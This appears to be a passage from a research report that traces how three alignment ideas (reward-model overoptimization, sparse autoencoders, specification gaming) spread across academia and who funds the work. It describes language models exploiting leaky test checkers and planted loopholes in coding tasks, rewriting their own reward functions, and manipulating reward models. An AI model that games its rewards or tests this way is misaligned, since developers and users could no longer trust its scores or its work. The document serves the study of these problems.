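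The 2022 experiment left unclear how the amount of human feedback affects the curve. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) proposed in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* that the best achievable improvement grows with the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. Their reasoning is that M comparisons can involve at most 2M different answers. If answer quality follows a bell curve, the best of 2M random answers is only about √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the average, and the comparisons cannot reliably guide improvement beyond that.

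Extra data therefore raises the ceiling only slowly. Ignoring constants, going from 1,000 comparisons to 1,000,000 doubles the logarithm and raises the ceiling by about 41%. The experiments used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the results, a much better fit than growth in proportion to the number of comparisons or to its square root.

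Each of the five papers extends the 2022 work to a new setting or method, so all of them count as uptake.

### Who wrote the papers and who paid

Three of these papers are well-known follow-ups, and the others came from searches for the idea's name. Because the sample isn't random and favours papers led from universities, it can't show what share of all work on overoptimization comes from independent groups. The table also includes the original paper and *Correlated Proxies* (2024), which cites both Gao and colleagues and the ensembles paper. *Correlated Proxies* proposes a new definition of reward hacking (the broader term) and a remedy for it. "Not coded" means that the entry has not been checked yet, which is different from "undeclared".

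| Paper | Where the authors worked | Funding named | Company links | Class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, 2022 | OpenAI | None | All authors | Undeclared (company staff) |
| Coste and colleagues, 2023 | Cambridge, University College London (UCL) | None | None listed | Undeclared |
| Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024 | UCL, Carnegie Mellon, Berkeley, Google DeepMind | Gatsby Charitable Foundation, NSF, US Navy and Army research offices, CI Fellowship | One Google DeepMind co-author; three smaller companies as extra affiliations | Other-funded, with company flag |
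| *Correlated Proxies*, 2024 | Not coded | Open Philanthropy fellowship, NSF, Semiconductor Research Corporation, a US defence fellowship | Semiconductor Research Corporation, an industry consortium | Linked |
| Rafailov and colleagues, 2024 | Stanford, UMass Amherst, UT Austin | Open Philanthropy, Center for AI Safety, EA Ventures, NSF, US Air Force and Navy research offices, Bosch, UT Austin | Bosch money | Linked |
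| Wolf and colleagues, 2025 | UCL, Bologna, UK AI Security Institute | A UK research council (EPSRC) | None listed | Other-funded |
| Aouad and colleagues, 2026 | MIT | Not coded | None listed | Not coded |

Of the six follow-ups, two are linked to safety philanthropy, two have other funding, one does not declare its funding, and one is not coded. Neither of the two papers with other funding is a clear example of independent uptake.

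*Confronting Reward Model Overoptimization with Constrained RLHF*, by Moskovitz and colleagues, names several public funders and a charity with no obvious interest in AI risk. But one author was at Google DeepMind, which has its own alignment researchers, so we would exclude the paper if we set aside those with company links. The paper also shows that funding databases can be incomplete. Its record in NSF's public repository lists only one award number, although the paper names two NSF grants as well as the other funders.

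Wolf and colleagues have no company link, and the only funder they name is a research council. But one of them, Robert Kirk of the UK AI Security Institute, also co-wrote the ensembles paper, and the team started its smaller proxies from a model that Coste and colleagues had published. The other two authors may well be new to the idea, but they had help from someone who already worked on it.

The ensembles paper has no funding statement, so its class is not very informative. One of its authors, David Krueger, appeared earlier as a commentator on the alignment field and is hardly an outsider to it. A coder would want to look up all four authors' grants before drawing any conclusion.

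How a paper's funding is classified can depend on how its authors write their acknowledgments. Rafailov and colleagues thank the funders of two whole laboratories, at UMass Amherst and UT Austin, including Open Philanthropy, the Center for AI Safety and EA Ventures. If the acknowledgments had listed only the grants that paid for these experiments, the paper might have been classified as other-funded. They don't cover funding for the four authors at Stanford.

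The MIT paper is the most promising candidate for independent adoption. It shares no authors with the other papers and approaches the problem through information theory instead of new training methods. Its funding would be worth checking first.

A longer list would include *InfoRM* (2024), *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF* (2024), *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) and *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025). All four propose remedies, and the last reruns the constrained method of Moskovitz and colleagues with a learned reward model and a gold model to check it. These papers show that the idea is widely used, but we can't tell who is using it until somebody codes the papers for affiliation and funding.

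### An idea that is useful for selling chatbots

Even a table full of independent groups would not remove the difficulty raised earlier. Overoptimization damages products, so a company can want to fix it without worrying about advanced AI. Coste and colleagues asked their models for the closest airport to Seattle. The model trained hard against a single proxy named the right one, then went on for a long paragraph, repeating that it was a major hub for several airlines and a popular destination. Gao and colleagues had seen similarly long-winded answers in other experiments.

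Gao and colleagues, who wrote the original paper, had both kinds of motive. They wrote that studying the effect could be critical for "avoiding dangerous misalignment of future AI systems", and ended by hoping to connect theoretical and experimental work on alignment. This is why overoptimization counts as an alignment idea. They also worked for OpenAI, which trained its models on human feedback, and their experiments used the same setting as InstructGPT, its earlier project to make models follow instructions. A researcher who takes up the idea might share either motive or neither.

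The questions researchers chose to work on are more informative than their stated reasons, because the questions can be compared with the list of suggestions Gao and colleagues left. Moskovitz and colleagues describe making models behave as people prefer as "the alignment problem", and Aouad and colleagues mention possible catastrophic outcomes, but these statements don't help much because an opening paragraph takes little effort to write.

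Some of the suggestions would help anyone who trains a chatbot, such as trying other settings and forms of optimisation, making reward models more robust, and studying repeated rounds of feedback. The five papers described above took up all of these. Another suggestion, studying what Gao and colleagues called "adversarial Goodhart", matters mainly to people who worry about more capable systems. The name comes from Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Here, the model actively manipulates the reward model instead of drifting into outputs that it scores wrongly. None of the five papers focuses on this.

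They also provide little evidence about another gap that Gao and colleagues pointed out, between the labels people give and what those people want. All five judged their results with a model or an automatic measure, so none could have detected this gap.

These gaps don't show that the groups are indifferent to safety. Gao and colleagues said that their models weren't powerful enough to manipulate a reward model, and most of the follow-ups trained models of similar size or smaller. A university group that wanted to study the adversarial case in 2023 or 2024 might have had no suitable model. Studying the other gap requires human raters, and avoiding that cost was the reason for using a gold model.

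## Following one idea: sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders have two origins, only one of them in alignment research, so a group can use the method without having taken anything from that field. Most work on reward-model overoptimization, by contrast, goes back to one experiment at OpenAI.

### How the method works

When a language model processes a word, each of its layers represents the word as a list of numbers, called an activation. A single number is usually hard to interpret because it responds to several unrelated things. One common hypothesis is that a model represents more concepts than the list has numbers, so each concept corresponds to a pattern spread over many numbers. An activation would then be roughly the sum of the few patterns that apply to the current word. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover those patterns, which researchers call features.

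It does this by converting the activation x into a list of feature strengths, f, and then rebuilding the activation from that list. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*, use this standard form:

f = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

rebuilt x = W_dec f + b_dec

The W's are tables of numbers and the b's are offsets, all learned in training. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, so most features can be off at any moment. Each column of W_dec holds the pattern for one feature. There are far more features than numbers in the activation. *InterPLM* (2024), for example, describes sparse autoencoders that rewrite 320 numbers as 10,240 features.

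Training adjusts the W's and b's to make this loss as small as possible:

loss = squared error of the rebuilt activation + λ × sum of the feature strengths

The second term is the sparsity penalty, and λ sets how heavily it counts. Suppose an activation has only two numbers, (3, 4), and the autoencoder has three features with the patterns A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). The autoencoder can rebuild the activation perfectly from A at strength 3 and B at strength 4, or from C alone at strength 5. The strengths add up to 7 for A and B but only 5 for C, so if λ is 0.1, the losses are 0.7 and 0.5. Training therefore favours C alone, whereas the two options would tie without the penalty.

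Because of the penalty, the autoencoder also learns to understate the strengths of its features a little. If C has a strength of 4.95 instead of 5, the squared error rises to 0.0025, but the penalty falls to 0.495, so the loss is slightly lower. Some later versions avoid this by penalising the number of active features instead of their strengths.

A person, or more often another language model, labels a feature by looking at the texts on which it is strongest and writing a short description such as "baseball". Researchers can also *steer* the model by setting the baseball feature to a high value, rebuilding the activation and letting the model continue. If the label is right, the replies should drift towards baseball.

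### Two lines of descent

The older line of work began in the 1990s, when the neuroscientists Bruno Olshausen and David Field studied how the visual cortex might represent a scene with only a few active cells out of many. Machine learning researchers developed this into dictionary learning, which searches for a set of patterns that can reproduce any given input by adding a few of them together. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) credit the sparse autoencoder itself to Andrew Ng's 2011 lecture notes. Alireza Makhzani and Brendan Frey applied a version of it to images in 2013, and others used it on word representations in 2018.

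This line of research reached transformers, the type of network behind today's language models, in 2021, when Yun, Chen and colleagues analysed all 12 layers of BERT, a Google language model, in *Transformer visualization via dictionary learning*. The team included Olshausen and Yann LeCun, then at Facebook. Earlier work had found that the representation of the word "apple" was a mixture of 0.16 "fruit", 0.22 "mobile&IT", 0.09 "dessert" and some other ingredients. The team proposed that a transformer's activations could be split up in the same way.

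In BERT's lowest layer, one of the features Yun and colleagues found responded to the word "left" in any sense, including left wings and left halfbacks. By the fourth layer, its strongest responses were all to the verb, as in "he left the house". A simple classifier given only the strength of this feature could tell the verb from other uses with an F1 score of 96.5, slightly above the 96.3 of a BERT model they had trained for the task. They wrote that they wanted a tool for understanding how transformers work, and didn't present it as a way to make AI systems pursue intended goals.

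Yun and colleagues used an algorithm to search for the best combination of patterns for each activation. The encoder in a sparse autoencoder replaces this search with one quick calculation, which makes it practical to process a large model.

Alignment research on sparse autoencoders began with the problem of neurons that respond to several unrelated things. Researchers at Anthropic described the problem in small artificial networks in 2022. In 2023, a group at Anthropic and a small team from the alignment community, led by Hoagy Cunningham, each trained sparse autoencoders on language models to address it. In 2024, Anthropic applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published their own versions.

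Under the definition used here, the alignment idea is that wide sparse autoencoders can split a large language model's activity into features that people can understand, monitor and change. Yun and colleagues had come close to this idea without an alignment motive. The autoencoder itself does not qualify, because it did not come from alignment research.

A paper's citations can't show whether its use of sparse autoencoders comes from older research on dictionary learning or from recent work on language models, since authors commonly cite both. *PairSAE* (2026), a paper on protein models, traces the method to Olshausen and Field, then cites Anthropic and Cunningham's team for showing that it yields interpretable features in language models. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites both a 2010 paper on dictionary learning and Cunningham's team.

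Asking what a group borrowed is more informative. Stevens and colleagues mention the 2013 work on images, but they took their autoencoder design from Anthropic's reports. They also followed Anthropic in rescaling the activations before training and, when steering, in adding back whatever the autoencoder failed to rebuild. Without the references to Anthropic, several steps of their method would have no stated source, so their paper counts as using the alignment line of work. A group that only applied the 2011 recipe to its own data would not count.

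### Two communities and one label

The same difficulty affects the whole field of interpretability, which has an academic branch and an alignment branch. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024), in *Mechanistic?*, wrote the fullest account of how the two came about. They begin with the term "mechanistic interpretability", which they find in use with four meanings:

- research that finds the causal mechanisms inside a network, which requires intervening on its internal activity;
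- any research that describes a network's internals;
- any research from the mechanistic interpretability community;
- any research on interpretability, especially of language models.

In the third sense, the label describes a paper's authors, not its methods or aims. Saphra and Wiegreffe use this sense explicitly when they discuss the history. They assign a paper to the mechanistic community if its lead authors entered the field through that community or the alignment community, and to the older academic community if its lead authors have close ties to the interpretability researchers at the main language-processing conferences.

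That older community had been publishing analyses of language models since at least 2016. It held its first BlackboxNLP workshop in 2018, and by 2020 the largest language-processing conference had a track for interpretability. Its researchers were already studying single neurons, training small classifiers on a model's activity, and intervening in the model to see what changed.

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, introduced the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020 in work on image models. He wanted to distinguish his approach from saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a decision and which many researchers had come to distrust. The approach was new in computer vision, but when Olah's group, by then at Anthropic, turned to language models in 2021, other researchers in that field were already pursuing much the same goals with similar methods.

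The newcomers who followed often came from outside language processing, or from outside machine learning, because they believed that language models posed an existential risk. Until mid-2023 they published mainly on forums and blogs and met at invitation-only workshops. Some argued against publication because it might speed up dangerous capabilities. Many academics didn't know this work existed, and once they saw it, several complained publicly that the newcomers were reinventing old methods. As an example, Saphra and Wiegreffe cite a popular guide by Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, in which he counted one technique as mechanistic but not the paper he credited for it.

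According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, the academics adopted the label to signal that they were part of the conversation, because the new community had the energy and the resources. Prospective doctoral students were asking to work on mechanistic interpretability, and supervisors need students. Charities linked to effective altruism, a movement that many safety donors belong to, had given millions of dollars in grants for it. Student societies at elite universities discussed it over free meals. Most new interpretability research came from the mechanistic community anyway, so the label came to cover everyone in the field.

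These are reasons for changing a label, which is easy to do. A professor who had studied the internals of language models since 2017 could call the work mechanistic in 2023 without adopting any new ideas. Part of the growth in papers with that label is therefore relabelling, and nobody has measured how much. Saphra and Wiegreffe support their account with social media posts, workshop records and published papers, not a survey. They also write as researchers who knew the older field, though they credit the newcomers with making interpretability popular.

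A survey from Wrocław seems to contradict them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, write that academics have not broadly adopted the word "mechanistic". They found 23 publications for 2024 in Web of Science that matched both "mechanistic interpretability" and "machine learning", compared with 960 for "interpretable machine learning". But Web of Science covers the main machine learning conferences poorly, and the AI Safety Research Tracker found 657 interpretability papers at three of them. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka also warn that many researchers do this kind of work without using the term, and that biologists and physicists use similar words for something else.

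Tracking the method measures adoption better than tracking the label, because training a sparse autoencoder is a specific act.

### Image models and proteins

University groups also applied the method to models other than chatbots. Stevens and colleagues, at Ohio State University, trained sparse autoencoders on CLIP, an OpenAI model that learned from images with captions. One feature responded to the Brazilian flag, views of Rio de Janeiro and the pavement pattern at Copacabana, but not to the Argentinian flag or Machu Picchu. In DINOv2, which learned from images alone, the nearest equivalent responded most strongly to lamps. The group could also change the model's guess about a bird's species by suppressing the feature for one of its markings.

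Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek (2025), in *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders*, extracted more than 120 concepts from CLIP and used them to look for bias in classifiers of celebrity photographs. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* (2025) addresses a known weakness of CLIP, which may report a tiger if somebody writes "tiger" across a picture of something else. Adjusting the right features gave the best defence so far against this trick. The method became familiar enough for *Sparse CLIP* (2026) to call it "a well-established tool" for language models and to propose making CLIP's own representations sparse during training instead.

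Protein research is further from the concerns of AI developers. A protein language model reads a chain of amino acids much as a chatbot reads words, and biologists would like to know what it has learned. *InterPLM* used 5 million protein sequences to train 20 sparse autoencoders on each of six layers of one such model, ESM-2. According to *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (2026), *InterPLM* identified thousands of features for binding sites, structural motifs and functional domains, and was later published in *Nature Methods*.

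The enzyme paper uses a sparse autoencoder with 16,384 features, exactly 64 of which are active for each amino acid. GPT-5 labeled all of the features, including 2,984 for places where other molecules bind. *ProtSAE* (2025) describes a version trained with biologists' annotations so that the features better match known biology. *PairSAE* extends the method to models that predict how proteins fold together.

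These groups have no obvious reason to care about alignment and don't sell chatbots, so they may be the kind of adopter the test is meant to find. The history in *PairSAE* also suggests that the method spread to protein research from work on language models.

### Tests on which the method did badly

In work on language models, sceptics of sparse autoencoders have been as productive as enthusiasts. The most debated test in later papers is *AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), which compared sparse autoencoders with simpler methods on two tasks, using two of Google's open Gemma models and 500 concepts for each setting. Most of the team were at Stanford.

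The first task was to detect whether a text contains a concept, and the second was to steer the model to include the concept in its replies. Another language model gave each reply three ratings from 0 to 2, for including the concept, following the instruction and fluency. The overall score was the harmonic mean of the three, which is zero if any rating is zero, so an unreadable reply scores zero even if it includes the concept.

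| Method | Detection (0.5 is guessing, 1 is perfect) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Asking the model in the prompt | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| LoRA, a cheap form of extra training | Not tested | 0.615 |
| Difference in means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder, existing labels | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Sparse autoencoder, feature chosen with examples | 0.917 | 0.157 |

"Difference in means" is the average activation on texts with the concept minus the average on texts without it. It is very easy to compute, and it beat the sparse autoencoder on both tasks. Even a classifier that only counted words reached 0.914 on detection.

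The last row shows what happened when Wu and colleagues used labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept. Detection improved greatly, so the existing labels had often pointed to the wrong feature, but steering didn't improve at all. Wu and colleagues accept that poor labels explain part of the result. They also note that the simpler methods need someone to name the concept in advance, while a sparse autoencoder can find concepts nobody was looking for, an advantage their benchmark could not measure.

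Jørgensen and Hansen, at the Technical University of Denmark, studied feature labels in what they called a partial rebuttal of AxBench. They ran posts from 11 Stack Exchange forums through the larger Gemma model and labeled each feature with the tag that users had given to the posts on which it was active. With these labels, steering came close to the LoRA score from AxBench, though prompting was still better.

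Jørgensen and Hansen's result is a little weaker than it sounds, because they compared their scores with the published LoRA score and did not run LoRA on their own concepts. Prompting did better on the new concepts than on the old ones, possibly because the new labels were simpler, and LoRA might have improved too. They also kept only the 50 best matches from each set. They call steering "controlled damage" to the model and think it is of limited use in products but useful in research for checking that a label is right.

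Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, raise a more basic doubt by showing that a sparse autoencoder can rebuild its input well from the wrong features. They built artificial data in which they knew all the true features. Three of the four leading types of sparse autoencoder recovered only 7% to 9% of these features, although they explained about 71% of the variation in the data.

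Korznikov and colleagues used activations from real models to compare trained autoencoders with versions in which they had fixed either the patterns or the choice of active features at random. The random versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, against 0.90 for the trained ones, and 0.73 for editing the model's behaviour, against 0.72. If a random feature can get a convincing label, the label is poor evidence that the model uses that feature. This should worry the protein researchers too, although nobody in this group of papers ran the same comparison on a protein model.

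*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) tests the benchmarks themselves, using 35 sparse autoencoders trained on artificial data, some deliberately broken ones, and a perfect one built from the known answers. A sound benchmark should rank the perfect one first and the broken ones last.

All of these critics count as adopters. AxBench's acknowledgments credit Open Philanthropy, so the largest safety donor helped fund the best-known case against a method that Hendrycks thinks owes its popularity to grantmakers. One grant doesn't refute him, but it shows that a funding tie doesn't reliably make researchers favor an idea.

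### What happened after DeepMind stepped back

In April 2024, the two main goals of Google DeepMind's interpretability team were to scale sparse autoencoders to larger models and to do more basic science on them (Nanda, 2024, *Progress Update #1 from the GDM Mech Interp Team*). That summer the team released Gemma Scope, a free collection of trained sparse autoencoders for the Gemma models.

In March 2025 the team published negative results and gave the method lower priority. In *White-box Methods for AI Control*, an onstage conversation published by FAR.AI, Joshua Clymer asked Nanda whether the team had given up on sparse autoencoders. "Basically", Nanda replied, and the audience laughed. He added that for a bit over a year, most people in the field had been really excited about sparse autoencoders.

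Some of the evidence against the method came from people working with him. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) tested whether sparse autoencoders (SAEs) help to train probes, which are small classifiers that read a model's activity, and got similar results from simple methods. In a forum post, *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*, they wrote that they "really wanted SAEs to win", but that SAEs repeatedly looked promising at first and then lost their advantage when compared with a strong enough method.

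DeepMind's change of priority is a natural test of why outside groups used the method. If they used it mainly because a leading laboratory championed it, they should have lost interest when the laboratory did. In 2024, Saphra and Wiegreffe considered a similar question about mechanistic interpretability as a whole. They expected that if the alignment community turned away from the field, many of its researchers might leave and some of the funding might disappear, but other researchers would carry on.

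Other researchers carried on with sparse autoencoders. Ten of the papers discussed here that use or test the method came out after March 2025, seven of them in 2026. Two of the ten, *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) and *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, examine how far one can trust the features found in image models. *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* appeared in April 2025, so its team must have done most of the work before DeepMind's announcement. The 2026 papers are therefore better evidence that researchers continued to use the method. Jørgensen and Hansen acknowledged in their conclusion that optimism about it had faded.

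However, we can't tell how many groups stopped from ten papers found by searching for sparse autoencoders. To find out, someone would have to count the papers on the method in each half-year before and after March 2025, and allow for the months between finishing a project and publishing it.

DeepMind was also not funding these groups, as far as their papers show. When it withdrew, the work lost an endorsement, but safety donors could still fund it, and Gemma Scope, which Jørgensen and Hansen relied on in 2026, was still free to download. The test therefore measures the effect of intellectual fashion, not of money.

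There is also a good reason the protein groups might not follow DeepMind. The disappointing results on language models mostly concern concepts that people could name beforehand, and a simple classifier detects those as well or better. A biologist who wants to know what a protein model has learned may not have a list of concepts to start from.

### Who paid for the work

The table lists every paper discussed in this section except the 2022–2024 reports in which Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepMind and Cunningham's team developed the method's current form, because those teams originated it rather than adopted it. The papers came from searches for the method by name in language, image and protein research, so they are not a random sample. "Not coded" means that the paper's funding has not been checked.

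| Paper | Date | Subject | Class and funding named |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yun and colleagues | March 2021 | Language (dictionary learning) | Not coded |
| Saphra and Wiegreffe | 2024 | History of the field | Undeclared |
| *InterPLM* | December 2024 | Proteins | Not coded |
| Wu and colleagues | January 2025 | Language, critical test | Linked: Open Philanthropy |
| Stevens and colleagues | February 2025 | Images | Not coded |
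| Zaigrajew and colleagues | February 2025 | Images | Not coded |
| Kantamneni and colleagues | 2025 | Language, critical test | Linked: MATS |
| *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders* | April 2025 | Images | Not coded |
| *ProtSAE* | September 2025 | Proteins | Not coded |
| *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* | September 2025 | Images | Not coded |
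| Kowalska and Kwaśnicka | November 2025 | Survey of the field | Not coded |
| *Sparse CLIP* | January 2026 | Images | Not coded |
| Korznikov and colleagues | February 2026 | Language, critical test | Not coded |
| Jørgensen and Hansen | May 2026 | Language, defence of the method | Other-funded: Novo Nordisk Foundation, Pioneer Centre for AI |
| *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* | May 2026 | Test of the benchmarks | Not coded |
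| *PairSAE* | June 2026 | Proteins | Not coded |
| *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* | June 2026 | Proteins | Not coded |
| *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* | September 2026 | Images | Not coded |

Only four of the 18 papers have been classified so far, and the table does not support a percentage. Kantamneni and colleagues' paper is classed as linked because its two lead authors did the work in Nanda's stream of MATS, the training programme for safety researchers, as they state in *Takeaways from our recent work on SAE probing*.

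Jørgensen and Hansen's paper is the clearest case of outside uptake in this table or the one on overoptimization. They use DeepMind's autoencoders and Anthropic's steering method, and they improve on the labels. Their funding came from the Pioneer Centre for AI, through a Danish research foundation, and from the Novo Nordisk Foundation, through a grant for "next generation explainability". A strict coder would flag the Novo Nordisk Foundation because it controls a drug company, but that company doesn't sell chatbots. The paper mentions alignment research once, as one of several possible uses. One would still have to check both authors' careers for ties.

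The four protein papers are the next ones to code, and they would take little time. If most of them declare only public or medical funding, they would show alignment-derived work spreading to researchers with neither safety funding nor a chatbot to improve. Coding them would also require checking what each paper borrowed. *InterPLM*, for example, takes its autoencoder design from an earlier paper, so its classification depends partly on which line of research that paper belongs to.

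## Following one idea: specification gaming and its other names

Specification gaming is hard to track by keyword because it has no settled name. Researchers have used at least half a dozen terms for systems that satisfy the literal objective but miss the intended result, and some use the same terms for other problems. Trends in the count of any one term can therefore differ from trends in use of the idea. Sparse autoencoders are easier to track because groups that train them nearly always use that name, so a search for it finds most of the work.

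### Where the terms came from

Goodhart's law, the oldest of the terms, goes back to a 1975 paper on British monetary policy by the economist Charles Goodhart. It applies to any measure that people turn into a target, in computing or elsewhere.

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) included "reward hacking" among five research problems about accidents in machine learning, and later papers trace the term to it. The team, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, described six ways reward hacking can arise, one of which was Goodhart's law. They also wrote that such accidents can be discussed without invoking superintelligence, and that talking about current systems is usually more productive. A researcher with no interest in existential risk could therefore take up the idea.

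In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues at DeepMind (2017) built a set of small test environments and used another name, "reward gaming", for one of the problems. Their co-author Victoria Krakovna started a public list of examples in April 2018 under the name "specification gaming". It began with about 30 cases, mostly from other people's lists, and anyone could submit more.

By April 2020 the list had about 60 cases, and *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) explained the idea on DeepMind's website. In one case, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red Lego block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside. The arm flipped the red block over instead. "Specification" includes the environment and its hidden assumptions as well as the reward. One simulated robot, which was supposed to walk, exploited a bug in the simulator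 by hooking its legs together and sliding along the ground.

Krakovna and colleagues pointed out that a developer of learning algorithms can see the flipped block as a good sign, because the agent found a new way to achieve the stated objective. This makes uptake of the idea harder to find, because a group may report the same behaviour as a success.

The term "shortcut learning" comes from a different community. In the same month, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), a team from Tübingen and Toronto, used it in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* for decision rules that do well on standard benchmarks but fail in harder conditions. For example, an image classifier may recognise cows by the grass around them and miss a cow on a beach. The team acknowledged that researchers already knew the problem under older names, such as "dataset bias" and the "Clever Hans effect" (after a horse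 that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its questioner's cues).

Amodei and colleagues illustrated their problems with an office-cleaning robot, which also helps to separate the terms. The example for shortcut learning is invented.

| Term | What the robot does |
|---|---|
| Goodhart's law | Its reward depends on how much bleach it uses, which normally goes with cleaning, so it pours bleach down the drain |
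| Reward hacking | Its reward depends on seeing no mess, so it closes its eyes |
| Specification gaming | The same, but the term also covers systems that have no reward, only some other objective |
| Reward tampering, or wireheading | It alters the sensor or program that computes its reward |
| Shortcut learning | In training, dirt was always on the grey carpet, so it cleans anything grey and fails in the next building |

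A robot that has learned a shortcut fails when conditions change, whereas one that games its specification can keep earning a high score indefinitely under the same conditions, because the score measures the wrong thing. Geirhos and colleagues weren't trying to make AI systems pursue intended goals in the alignment field's sense, so a group that uses their idea of shortcut learning hasn't necessarily taken anything from alignment research.

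### A formal definition

Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave what they describe as the first formal definition. They compare two ways of scoring behaviour: the true reward, which measures what we want, and a proxy, which the system optimises instead. The pair is *hackable* if there are two behaviours, A and B, that the two scores rank in opposite orders:

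proxy(A) < proxy(B) and true(A) > true(B)

A tie on either side doesn't count as a reversal. Their example is a robot that chooses which of three rooms to clean.

| True value of attic, bedroom, kitchen | Proxy's value for each | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes. The proxy prefers the attic alone to the other two rooms together |
| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
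| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes. The proxy prefers the attic and bedroom to the kitchen alone |

In these cases the robot either cleans a room or leaves it. Skalse and colleagues proved that if the robot may also act at random, with any probabilities, every proxy is hackable unless it ranks all behaviour exactly as the true reward does or gives everything the same score.

For example, the robot in the first row could toss a coin, clean the attic on heads and do nothing on tails. It would then average 0.5 on both the proxy and the true reward. If it cleans only the kitchen, it earns 0 from the proxy and 1 from the true reward. Tossing the coin therefore scores higher on the proxy but lower on the true reward, so a pair that was safe becomes hackable.

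Skalse and colleagues call their definition arguably too strict because it counts a reversal even if training would never reach the behaviours involved. A proxy that counts as hackable may therefore never lead to hacking. They advise validating a system trained on a learned reward before deploying it.

*Correlated Proxies*, one of the papers on overoptimization, instead defines reward hacking relative to a base policy, meaning how the system or a typical person behaves before any optimisation. Optimising a proxy counts as reward hacking only if it leaves the true reward lower than the base policy's. Suppose the base policy is human driving, which scores 6 on the true reward, a car trained on a proxy scores 8, and 10 is possible. The proxy is hackable under the 2022 definition, but the car isn't reward hacking under the later one. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward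 Hacking* (2025), which corrects faulty rewards with human feedback, adopts the later definition for one of its proofs and notes that this definition is less strict.

### How researchers use the terms in 2025 and 2026

Much of the recent work concerns language models that write code, where the proxy is usually a set of automatic tests. *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems* (2026) reports training four open models of 7 to 14 billion parameters on 1,461 programming problems, with rewards from a leaky test checker, and then auditing the results with a strict one. If a model passes the leaky checker much more often than the strict one, it has learned to exploit the leak.

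*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) measures the same problem by planting a loophole in each of 89 coding tasks, so that a program can detect whether an agent used it. The team released 2,225 records of agents at work, an average of 25 per task. Ten years earlier, Amodei and colleagues had similarly suggested planting vulnerabilities as "trip wires" and monitoring them. The 2026 team may have borrowed the idea or thought of it independently, and we can't tell which from the shared term "reward hacking".

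Specification gaming need not involve code. In one test from *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026), a model acts as a customer service agent and has to give each customer a link for rating the conversation. The score is how much more often the model leaves out the link for belligerent simulated customers than for friendly ones.

Recent papers disagree about how the terms relate:

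- *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* uses "gamed the specification" and "hacked" interchangeably, for any unintended action that scores highly.
- *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026), which introduced the planted loopholes, defines reward hacking as taking shortcuts that meet a task's formal requirements but violate its intended objective. That is very close to Krakovna's definition of specification gaming.
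- Shihab (2025), in *Detecting and Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning Systems*, treats specification gaming as one of six kinds of reward hacking.
- *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) makes reward hacking a property of the component that evaluates the agents, not of the agents themselves.

*SpecBench*, a 2026 benchmark for long programming tasks, uses "specification gaming" and "reward hacking" in the same heading and cites Skalse and Krakovna beneath it. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) groups two studies under reward hacking, one on specification gaming in reasoning models and one on models that rewrite their own reward functions. It warns that the two studies measure related but distinct phenomena.

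### How a search for a term goes wrong

A search for one name can miss papers that use another. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning where a program checks the answers, cites 14 works on reward hacking and closely related problems. Ten have "reward hacking" in the title. The other four use "Goodhart", "reward misspecification" or "reward gaming", and none of the 14 titles contains "specification gaming". The sample probably favours "reward hacking", because the citing paper uses that name.

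One of the four is by Skalse and colleagues. The preprint's title contains "Reward Hacking", but NeurIPS published the paper as *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming*, so anyone who searches the conference's titles for "reward hacking" will miss the paper that formally defines the term. Shihab's preprint also has a second title, *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests*, which contains none of the four main terms.

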